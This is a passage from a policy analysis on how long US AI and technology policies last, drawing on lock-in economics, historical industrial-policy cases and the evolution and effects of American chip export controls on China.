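| AI executive order, October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | A testing institute and a pilot research programme |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed and kept | An office and working relations with developers, now focused on security |
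| AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | Abandoned in May 2025, but not formally repealed by March 2026 | Legal uncertainty for exporters |
| Chip export controls, October 2022 | Amended and still in force | A licensing system that companies and China have had to plan around |

The 2023 order lasted less than 15 months. Most of it told agencies to write guidance, produce reports or start programmes, so it would probably count as mutable under Lowande and Poznansky's rules. Its requirement that developers report their safety tests depended on officials continuing to demand the reports. Revoking the order did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under it. Trump told two senior advisers to review those actions and replace or rescind them where appropriate.

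Programmes with staff or equipment lasted better. The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute to help carry out the order, and the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) describes the change as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security. An advocate of the original institute might call this a partial reversal, though redirecting a staffed office is easier than rebuilding one. The National AI Research Resource, which started as a pilot in 2024 and gives academics access to computing power and data, also outlived the order.

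Almost the opposite happened to the Diffusion Framework, whose text outlasted its effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, reports that the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Companies had been due to start complying two days later by GAO's timetable, and with some provisions only in January 2026. The rule therefore had almost no time to change what anyone built or bought.

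Commerce issued new guidance the same day, including advice on stopping the diversion of chips (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). Formal repeal was slower. The department sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. A researcher who counted only formal repeals that spring would have classed the rule as still in place.

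The chip controls lasted and the Diffusion Framework did not, although the same bureau wrote both under the same statute, so legal authority alone cannot explain the difference. The chip controls may have lasted because they were older. By January 2025 companies had worked with them for more than two years, while the framework was a few days old. Another possible explanation, which fits the most robust finding in the research on revocation, is that the two presidents agreed on the chip controls. The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips, but they disagreed about rationing computing power to much of the rest of the world. These two cases alone cannot show which explanation matters more.

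### What a statute adds

In a guide to how long health policies last, the Arizona Public Health Association (AzPHA, 2026) writes that statutes are the hardest policies to reverse because a president needs Congress to change or repeal them. An administration still has some freedom over how it implements them.

Congress may write into law some of the programmes that the 2023 AI order left behind. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to do so for the renamed testing institute, and 29–0 for the National AI Research Resource, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Members of both parties thus supported keeping programmes that had grown up around an order Trump revoked. Committee votes are only an early step, however. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was also working on a broader draft that would combine both programmes with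 limits on state AI laws. Including them in a more controversial bill could delay them, or make them law if that bill passed.

A statute can preserve an institution without making it effective. The testing bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money, and Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient". A future administration could also appoint leaders with little interest in the work, and it might be able to let the office shrink without the vote that repeal would require.

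Freitas-Groff also examined a smaller set of federal bills and found broadly similar persistence, though bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. Winning a vote now may therefore affect how strong a policy is more than whether it exists. Durability also makes mistakes harder to correct. A law that fixed the computing power at which a model counts as dangerous could be out of date within a few years but remain in force for decades. Congress can reduce that risk by establishing the institution in law and letting its staff set the technical thresholds, but a later administration could then change the thresholds without asking Congress.

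## How a temporary measure can have lasting effects

A five-year programme can affect where an industry grows for the rest of the century. Its effect normally fades once the money stops, but it can last or even grow where there are *increasing returns*, meaning that a technology or a place becomes more attractive as more people adopt it or work there. S can then be greater than 1 in the product E × S × R.

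### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. Users arrive one at a time and keep whatever they choose. Half of them start out preferring A and half B, and nobody can predict which kind of user will arrive next. For someone who prefers A, the payoffs are:

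- from choosing A: a + r × (number who already chose A)
- from choosing B: b + r × (number who already chose B)

Here a is larger than b, and r is the amount each earlier adoption adds to the payoff, for example because engineers learn from use and improve the design. Users who prefer B have similar payoffs with the preference reversed.

At first all users pick their favourite, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one at random with each new user. But if B ever gets more than (a − b)/r adopters ahead, even people who started out preferring A will choose B, and its lead will only grow from then on. Economists call this *lock-in*.

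Suppose a lead of ten adopters is just enough to win over the other group. Each technology then has an even chance of taking the whole market, and one of them does so after 100 adoptions on average. If a government buys five units of A before anyone else has chosen, A's chance rises to 75%. If it waits until B is 50 ahead, buying five units achieves nothing. It would have to buy more than 40 to give A a chance again, and buying 60 would give A the whole market. Arthur therefore warns that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance is on a "razor-edge", because small subsidies fail to revive the weaker one and large subsidies drive out the stronger.

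The better technology may not win. According to Arthur, petrol cars gained their decisive edge over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead. He cites later engineering studies suggesting that steam might have been better if it had received equal development.

Lock-in is not inevitable, however. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so it shares the market with other sources of electricity. Two technologies can also coexist if the benefits of further adoption run out before either dominates the market. But Arthur (1989) argues in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that lock-in can get worse when users try to predict what others will choose.

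### Why timing matters so much

An urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball gives a simpler picture of timing. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If r of the n balls are red, the expected number of red balls after the next draw is r + r/n. Dividing by the new total, n + 1, gives r/n, so the expected share of red after the next draw always equals the current share.

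At the start, the expected final share of red is therefore 1/2. Adding one red ball before the first draw raises it to 2/3. After 100 draws the urn holds 102 balls. If there are 51 of each colour, one extra red ball raises the expected final share only to 52/103, or about 0.505, and raising it to 2/3 would take 51.

The early ball has a large effect, but white still ends up with the majority in one case out of four. Similarly, a government that acts early gets a large effect for its money, but it only improves a technology's chances, and it must choose that technology when it knows least about which one to support.

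### Learning curves

Producers can have increasing returns too, because workers and engineers find cheaper ways to make something the more of it they make. A learning curve describes this as:

**unit cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^−b**

If the cost falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles, b is about 0.32. When the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the thousandth about $11.

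Suppose a leading firm has made 4,000 units and its rival 1,000, and both are on this curve. The leader is two doublings ahead, so the rival's unit cost is 56% higher. The rival catches up when its cumulative output matches the leader's, and the timing depends on how much each makes from now on. The table shows the rival's unit cost compared with the leader's when the leader makes 1,000 units a year.

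| Years later | Rival makes 1,000 a year | Rival makes 2,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% higher | 56% higher |
| 1 | 34% higher | 18% higher |
| 3 | 20% higher | Equal |
| 10 | 8% higher | 12% lower |

If both firms produce the same amount, the cost gap never quite closes, but it soon becomes small enough for cheap labour or electricity to outweigh it. For example, a rival whose first unit cost 20% less would match the leader's costs after two years. Firms also learn from each other. If half of what each firm learned reached the other, the initial gap would be 14% instead of 56%.

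A lead based on experience therefore lasts only if the leader keeps selling at least as much as its rivals. A policy that cuts the leader off from a large foreign market can reduce its future learning as well as its sales.

### Clusters and shared standards

Firms in the same industry often gather in one place, which economists call *agglomeration*. They can share expensive facilities, find specialised workers more easily and learn from one another. Each new firm makes the place more attractive to the next, so a cluster can continue after whatever started it has ended.

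Shared technical standards work in a similar way. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the railways it connects to use the same one.

European governments deliberately created such a standard for mobile phones. In 1987 they agreed to introduce a single digital system, GSM, and the European Community reserved radio frequencies for it. Manufacturers could sell the same phone across Europe, and each country that adopted GSM made it more useful to the next. The United States let its operators choose between competing systems. GSM became the most widely used digital standard of its generation, and Nokia of Finland and Ericsson of Sweden were among the largest suppliers.

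The standard outlasted the advantage. Companies outside Europe could make GSM phones too, and in 2013 Nokia agreed to sell its phone business after losing out to newer smartphones. It is hard to know how much the 1987 decision contributed to Nokia's rise, because no one can observe how the company would have done without GSM.

### French cotton under Napoleon's blockade

Wars have provided better comparisons. In 1806 Napoleon tried to close the ports of continental Europe to British goods. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, the draft of a later article, used the blockade's uneven success as a natural experiment. Smugglers could enter southern Europe much more easily than the north, so the cost of delivering British cotton yarn rose sharply for northern France but only slightly for the south. On average, the route from London to a French *département* (district)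 lengthened from the equivalent of 379 kilometres of overland travel to 1,055.

At the time, Britain led the world in spinning cotton by machine, and it banned the export of the machines and the emigration of skilled workers. French manufacturers had obtained blueprints but lacked practical experience, which they gained during the blockade. The number of mechanical spindles in the French Empire rose from about 380,000 in 1803 to 1.4 million in 1812. Juhász compared 88 districts and found that those with more protection added more spindles. Protection had no similar effect on wool or leather, so a general boom in the north is an unlikely explanation.

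The effect lasted for most of the century. For each extra spindle a district had in 1812 because of protection, it had two to three extra in 1840 and five to six in 1887. The total number of spindles in France roughly tripled by 1840 and had grown almost fivefold by 1887, so the protected districts' lead mostly grew in proportion to the industry. Leftover equipment can't explain this, since an early spinning machine lasted only about ten years. The benefit to local industry in general didn't last as long. According to the published version, Juhász (2018), the protected districts had higher industrial output per person only up to the second half of the nineteenth century.

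However, French protection outlasted the wars. France banned British cotton and woollen textiles until 1860, as Pseudoerasmus (2016) points out in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, a blog post critical of the study. The post also quotes an estimate that French cotton spinners in the late 1850s produced about 40% as much per worker as British ones. French cotton firms did become exporters, and cotton goods made up 7.5% of French exports by 1828. So the study is good evidence that a temporary difference in protection can decide where in a country an industry settles, but weaker evidence that temporary protection lets a country catch up with the leader.

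It offers even less support to a country that is already ahead. In an interview for *Testing the infant-industry argument* (Smith, 2018), Juhász said that such arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". A leading country that bans exports to a rival gives the rival's producers much the same shelter that the blockade gave spinners in northern France.

### American wartime research

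A country at the frontier can pay for research instead. President Roosevelt set up a committee to fund military research in 1940 and expanded it by executive order into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) in 1941. The office lasted only for the war, but it signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in today's money. At the peak, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

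In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) grouped patents by county and field of technology, and compared the groups that had received more OSRD funding with those that had received less. Patenting followed similar trends in both before 1940. In the better-funded groups, it jumped during the war, fell back when the war ended, and then rose sharply. By 1970 the most heavily funded groups were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed radar, communications patents rose almost 30-fold during the war and then fell to near their old level, but by 1965 they were at more than ten times that level.

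Gross and Sampat's findings on this delayed growth are what one would expect from a growing cluster. New companies started up in the funded areas, other companies moved in, and patenting became less concentrated in a single dominant firm. Patents that cited OSRD inventions didn't drive the growth, and neither did patents by the office's own contractors. Later government research money went to many of the same places, but it doesn't explain the growth either, because the effect was about as large where there was little of it.

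The office didn't choose its projects at random, so it may have funded promising places that would have grown anyway. But it chose them to win the war quickly, and the similar trends before 1940 make it less likely that the funded places were already growing faster. A bigger problem is that patenting fell after the war in areas with little funding, so part of the gap may reflect research that moved from those areas to the funded ones.

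A comparison between countries is more useful for assessing national advantage. Gross and Sampat found that in the most heavily funded fields, American patenting after the war was over 40% higher, relative to patenting in Britain and France, than the pattern in unfunded fields would predict. General war damage in Europe can't explain this difference, because it would have affected the unfunded fields too, but damage specific to European electronics could. Patents are an imperfect measure of wealth or military power, though electronics, where the effects were strongest, mattered a great deal to both.

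### The Tennessee Valley

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933, built dams, roads and a 650-mile navigation canal in one of the poorest parts of the United States. Federal support peaked in the early 1950s at about 10% of average household income in the region. In 1959 Congress made the Authority's power system pay for itself, and the subsidies soon became negligible.

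Congress had also considered creating similar authorities in other regions, but political disputes blocked the proposals. *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) compares counties in the Tennessee Valley with similar counties in six of those regions, with counties in the rest of the South, and with counties in the country as a whole. All three comparisons gave much the same result. From 1940 to 1960, employment in both farming and manufacturing grew about 10 to 12 percentage points faster per decade in the Tennessee Valley. After the subsidies ended, farm employment grew 13 to 16 points more slowly per decade than elsewhere, which erased the earlier gain. Manufacturing employment continued to grow faster, by about 3 points per decade, until 2000.

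The programme therefore had a lasting effect on manufacturing but a temporary effect on farming in the same counties, probably because factories benefit from being near other factories, while farms gain little from being near other farms.

An effect can last four decades without being permanent. *Persistence and Path Dependence* (Allen and Donaldson, 2021) separates the question of how long a temporary shock affects a local economy from the question of when it changes the final outcome. The model that Kline and Moretti fitted to their data implies a slow return to the old pattern as the dams and roads wear out.

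It also implies that the gains from clustering in the valley are offset by equal losses in the rest of the country. The programme's estimated national benefits of $23.8 billion still exceeded its costs of $17.3 billion, but only because the infrastructure itself made manufacturing more productive. A government that cares about national welfare therefore gains nothing by moving a cluster from one state to another. A government seeking an advantage over a rival might still want to draw a cluster away from the rival's country. But the model assumes that workers and capital move freely, which is roughly true between American counties and much less true across national borders.

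### Cities that recovered and keyboards that may not be so bad

Some evidence suggests that history matters less than these cases imply. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein studied the Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War, which destroyed much of some cities and barely damaged others. Most of the damaged cities had regained their former place in the ranking of Japanese cities within about 15 years. Davis and Weinstein conclude that geography largely determines which regions are densely populated, while increasing returns affect how large the differences become. Studies of bombing elsewhere have had mixed results, according to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*.

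The Japanese result gives reason to doubt that a single shock will displace an established centre. Bombing destroyed buildings, but it left the harbours, the survivors' skills and the expectation that other people would come back. In the urn model, this is like removing balls after thousands of draws, when the proportions have largely settled. The result is less informative about new industries, which have no established centre to return to.

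The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have challenged the idea of lock-in. According to an encyclopedia entry on path dependence at FindLaw, the term usually means being stuck with "something bad", or at least shut out of something better, which is much harder to show than that history mattered. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Arthur called "manifestly inefficient" for modern touch-typing, citing a report that the rival Dvorak layout was 35% faster. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the evidence for Dvorak was poor. The best-known study came from the US Navy, where August Dvorak, the patent holder, was serving at the time. A more careful government test in 1956 found no case for retraining typists.

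Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a choice that looks wrong only in hindsight is not a market failure. To show a failure, a critic would have to identify a better option that people could have recognised at the time and adopted at a reasonable cost, and Liebowitz and Margolis found hardly any convincing examples. They also stress that the owner of a better technology can win early users by cutting its price, renting it out or paying the cost of switching, which Arthur's model leaves out.

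This critique weakens the case for government correcting bad technologies more than the case for seeking national advantage. A country can profit from an industry that settled there by accident even if the technology is good. But if owners of better technologies can usually enter the market, lock-in protects a leader only against rivals that are slightly better.

### When a short push lasts

A temporary measure needs more than increasing returns to have lasting effects. Almost all of the long-run effect of the wartime research contracts came from the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. The French cotton industry also grew in places that already had much of what it needed. Wartime factories in the American South had less to build on. *World War II and the Industrialization of the American South* (Jaworski, 2017) found that counties which received more wartime investment did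 not grow differently afterwards, despite a boom during the war. The Tennessee Valley was also poor, but the government spent heavily there for two decades and provided the power and transport that factories needed. A short push probably has its best chance where the skills and suppliers already exist. Elsewhere a government may have to pay for those as well, which takes longer.

To have lasting effects, a temporary measure also has to be large relative to the existing activity in a field. OSRD raised the government-funded share of patents to more than five times its pre-war level. The same spending would have less effect on a mature industry, just as one red ball has little effect in an urn of 102.

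A country gains an advantage over others only if the benefits also stay at home. Practical knowledge of cotton spinning spread slowly in 1806 because people learned it on the job and Britain stopped skilled workers from leaving. Smith reports Juhász's view that multinational companies can now move technology and people around the world much more easily. A modern subsidy might therefore create a lasting cluster whose knowledge soon reaches rivals.

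These conditions come from a small and unusual set of cases. Economists study programmes that were large, well documented and apparently important, while a small programme that achieved nothing may leave little to study. Suppose governments run 20 temporary programmes and five have lasting effects. If researchers study four of the five successes but only three of the 15 failures, 57% of the published cases will be successes, compared with a true rate of 25%. Nobody knows how large this bias is for technology policy.

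Careful research design doesn't remove this selection problem. A good comparison group can show what the Tennessee Valley Authority did, but not how often similar programmes work. Napoleon's blockade avoids part of the problem, because he was not trying to help cotton spinners and disliked their dependence on imported cotton. But Juhász chose to study one of the fastest-growing and most innovative industries of the nineteenth century, and officials who support an emerging technology can't know in advance whether they have picked a similar industry.

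## Denying rivals critical inputs

A country that leads in a technology can try to protect its lead by withholding something its rivals need. American controls on advanced chips are the biggest current attempt. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them with machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Only a handful of companies can do each of these jobs, so a few governments acting together can cut off the supply.

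### How the controls work

Chip controls start from a performance threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security calculates a chip's *total processing performance* by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do per second by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200, for example, can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Chips above the threshold need a licence, and the bureau has usually presumed that it will refuse applications for China.

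Chip designers can respond to export controls by making chips that fall just below a threshold. In October 2022 the bureau restricted chips that combined high processing performance with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on H800s for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). A year later the bureau dropped connection speed from the test, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*, and the H800 came under control. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H200's processing performance.

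Withholding chips achieves little if the rival can make its own, so the controls also cover chipmaking equipment. According to Converge Digest, the American rule of October 2022 required licences for items that would help develop or produce semiconductors in China. The hardest machines to replace are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019.

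American export law normally covers goods that leave the United States or contain enough American parts. The *foreign direct product rule* extends it to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Because TSMC uses American machines and software, it may need an American licence to make an advanced chip for a Chinese customer, even if the chip never enters the United States.

Washington has also persuaded allies to pass their own controls. Japan and the Netherlands restricted some chipmaking equipment in 2023. The American update that October closed loopholes and matched their restrictions, according to The China Project's *The latest U.S. chip export controls*. Another update in December 2024 added 140 companies and organisations to the bureau's list of restricted buyers. It exempted countries whose controls were in line with American policy, such as Japan and the Netherlands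 (CSIS, *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*).

### The H200 decision

The controls mostly tightened for three years. Then, on 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a processing-performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under a set limit.

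The exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that American customers need. It also has to certify that total shipments of a chip to China will not exceed half of the total shipped to customers in the United States, that an independent American laboratory tests samples of each shipment, and that the buyer screens anyone who will use the chips remotely.

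The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the country on its way to China. A day after the bureau released the rule, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such imports (Mayer Brown, 2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but taxing the chips when they enter the country has much the same effect.

China's own government then limited the trade. The US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. But China withheld approval for large-scale imports, and by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

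### Rented chips and the defence bill

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, for example by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia and training its model over the internet. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had treated neither such rentals nor cloud software as exports, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

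The bureau closed much of this gap in November 2026. Its rule requires a licence to ship chips to a data centre, or to move them within a country, if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Unlike June's directive on Anthropic's models, the rule doesn't depend on treating remote use as an export. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's term for all AI.

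"Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Framework.

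Congress may soon put some of these policies into law. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes three export control bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026):

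- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips they send abroad.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment and give them 150 days to do so.

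Faisal (2026) gives the time limits in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* and also reports that negotiators softened the MATCH Act. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version of the act would have banned the work outright. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The House had yet to vote when the text came out, and the Senate and the President would also have to approve the bill.

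China's government objected to the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia, with White House support, had got a similar measure removed from the previous year's defence bill. This time, support for the bills grew after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how the company's chips reach China.

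### Turning lost compute into lost time

A simple formula gives a sense of how much time such controls can buy. Suppose a rival's compute would normally grow by a factor of g each year, and controls divide it by k at every date. The rival reaches any given level late, by as long as it takes compute to grow k-fold. If that takes d years, then g^d = k, so:

**delay ≈ ln(k) / ln(g)**

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At fivefold growth, a tenfold cut in a rival's compute sets it back ln(10)/ln(5), or about 1.4 years, and a halving sets it back about five months. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the tenfold cut would set the rival back 2.5 years.

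Cutting a rival's compute by 90% delays it by 1.4 years, and cutting it by 99% delays it by 2.9 years. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the remaining compute, blocking the next 9% of the original supply adds about as much delay as blocking the first 90%, and those last chips are usually the hardest to stop.

The table shows how a delay can shrink as a rival finds other ways to make progress. All the numbers are made up. The rival would have had 100 units of compute without controls, and compute grows fivefold a year. The last two rows convert savings in compute into equivalent units.

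| What the rival has | Units | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Legal supply only | 10 | 17 |
| Plus 5 units of smuggled chips | 15 | 14 |
| Plus 15 units rented abroad | 30 | 9 |
| Plus 10 units of extra domestic chips | 40 | 7 |
| Plus algorithms that need a third less compute | 60 | 4 |
| Plus copying that saves a further fifth | 75 | 2 |

Together, the workarounds reduce the delay from 17 months to two, though no single one removes most of it. The value of closing one workaround depends on the others. For example, the smuggled chips save the rival three months when it has ten other units, but less than one month when it has 40.

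The formula also assumes that controls reduce compute by a constant factor. If they slow its growth instead, the delay gets longer over time. For example, a rival whose compute grows fourfold a year instead of fivefold falls about seven weeks further behind each year.

Training delay is also a poor measure of how much a chip shortage limits the use of trained models. A country with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of a given model. If power or wealth comes mainly from running millions of AI agents, a chip shortage could matter more than a training delay of a few months suggests.

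### How large the gaps are

Huang told senators in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal. Estimates of the scale of smuggling are rough. In 2025 analysts at CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle estimate is less than a quarter of the number of H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong with American approval, so licensing decisions can matter more than smuggling.

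Renting restricted chips has probably been easier than smuggling them. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the Chinese company iFlyTek used restricted Nvidia A100 chips through cloud providers and other third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance" around the controls. The November rule makes large rentals harder, but a company could still rent 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected data centres. Those 7,000 chips could run a model for many users, though they would be hard to combine for one large training run.

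The effect of better algorithms depends on who has them. If everyone's algorithms improve so that the same result takes a third as much compute each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a tenfold cut in compute sets a country back ten months instead of 17. Improvements that only the restricted country has also shrink k. But when Chinese developers publish their methods, American companies can use them on many more chips.

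Jin and colleagues found signs that the controls pushed Chinese developers to save compute. After 2022, Chinese research shifted towards topics such as compressing models and running them with less compute. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers also made more copies of open language-model projects to work on. The weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

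The paper describes these changes as associations. Chinese companies were releasing popular open models in the same years, and China's government had encouraged open-source AI before the chip controls. But if the controls helped drive the shift, they also helped spread Chinese technology. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers use Chinese open models at similar rates.

Chip controls do nothing to stop distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A follower can use distillation to get close to the leader cheaply, but needs other methods to overtake the leader.

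### What happened to trade

The most detailed trade evidence comes from Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research centre. They compared exports affected by the American controls with unaffected exports, using monthly figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for 32 types of product, including chips and chipmaking machines.

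Under export controls meant to deny China the best chips, American chip exports to the country fell by 21%, about as much as a 4–7% export tax would have reduced them. Trade statistics group advanced AI chips with ordinary processors, which the controls mostly left alone, so exports of the advanced chips may have fallen much more.

American exports of chipmaking equipment to China showed no clear change, while exports from the other countries in the study rose by 66% on average, or about $11 billion a year. Exports from the European Union more than doubled, and Japan's rose by 65%. Most of the increase followed the October 2022 and November 2023 measures, and it took about eight months to appear.

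Bonnet and colleagues interpret this as an unintended effect of the controls, in which Chinese companies turned to other suppliers because they expected tighter restrictions. Their method accounts for general changes in trade between each pair of countries and for changes in each exporter's worldwide sales of each product, but not for a rise in China's own demand for chipmaking machines. China was already spending heavily on new factories, so some of the increase would probably have happened without the controls. Stockpiling may explain another part, because buyers order early when they expect a ban, and a machine bought before the ban can still make chips for years.

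Even so, the result suggests that neither the foreign direct product rule nor allied cooperation worked well everywhere. If either had, equipment exports from Europe and Japan should have fallen. Taiwan was the exception, as its exports of chips and equipment to China both fell. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to Taiwan's close ties to the American chip industry.

### What the controls cost American suppliers

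In a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani and colleagues examined American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. According to a summary by Bonnet and colleagues, the suppliers became more likely to end relations with those customers, and their profits, market value and employment fell. The Chinese companies rearranged their supply chains. An earlier version of the study put the lost market value at $130 billion.

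A fall in share prices reflects investors' expectations, and they may have feared further restrictions that never came. But lower profits can reduce research. Another study that Bonnet and colleagues cite found that American suppliers of restricted products innovated less afterwards, while restricted Chinese companies that had relied on American imports innovated more. Both effects would narrow the American lead.

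For AI chips, the cost to suppliers has probably been smaller. Because chips have been in short supply, Nvidia has sold other customers many of the chips it couldn't sell to China. The January rule's conditions about American orders and factory capacity would make little sense if chips were plentiful. The loss would be more serious in a slump, when Nvidia would need revenue from Chinese customers to fund its next designs.

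### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls helped China's chip industry by pushing Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, which officials had pressed them to do for decades with little success. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* makes this case in detail. The companies had preferred foreign chips because they were better, but the risk of losing foreign supplies gave them their own reason to buy Chinese, and their orders gave local suppliers money and experience.

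The strongest evidence comes from chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies supplied only about 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened, although the state had been supporting them since 2014. Their share reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%.

China's push for self-sufficiency is much older than the 2022 controls, however. China has spent an estimated $150 billion of public money since the current drive began in 2014. Earlier American restrictions on the telecoms company Huawei had also shown Chinese buyers that their supplies could stop. The question is how much of the increase came from the 2022 controls rather than from the existing trend.

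The answer depends heavily on how fast the Chinese share of the equipment market would have grown without the controls. Suppose the share was 12% in 2021. If it would have risen by two percentage points a year, it would have reached 20% in 2025, and the controls would account for 15 of the 23 points gained. If it would have risen by four points a year, they would account for only seven. Slow progress before 2021 is evidence for the lower rate, but nobody knows how much growth a decade of spending was about to produce.

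Market shares can also mislead. CSIS cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies will supply 50% of China's AI chips in 2026. If buyers in China bought 80 foreign chips and 20 Chinese ones, and controls then cut the foreign chips to 20, the Chinese share would rise from 20% to 50% even though Chinese companies sold no more chips than before. Beijing's own limits on H200 imports have the same effect.

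Chinese companies are making more AI chips. Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E, and at least nine Chinese companies have each passed 10,000 shipments or orders. But Alibaba's chip is reportedly comparable to the H20. If so, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong had about 40 times the processing performance of all the Zhenwu chips delivered. Beijing's willingness to leave them there suggests it values independence more than a quick gain in compute.

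CSIS credits the equipment controls with limiting China's ability to produce chips beyond the 7-nanometre generation, which was several years old when the controls began. The Dutch deserve some of that credit, because the lack of EUV machines would have held China back even without the 2022 rule. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype EUV machine using parts from older ASML models, but a machine that a factory can run day and night could still be years away.

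CSIS also reports that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022 after the controls, but these took effect in October, too late to explain most of a full year's decline. Chinese cities also went through long COVID-19 lockdowns that year, and worldwide demand for consumer electronics was weak.

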